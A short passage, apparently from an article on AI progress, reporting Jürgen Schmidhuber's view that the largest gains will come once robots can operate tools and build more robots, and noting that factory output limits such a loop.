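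Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, expects AI to overcome these obstacles but thinks the largest gains will begin when robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can use now. In his view, robots could then build more robots and improve the hardware as well as the software. That loop would have to wait for factories to produce the hardware, and nothing the two companies have published about their research measures it.
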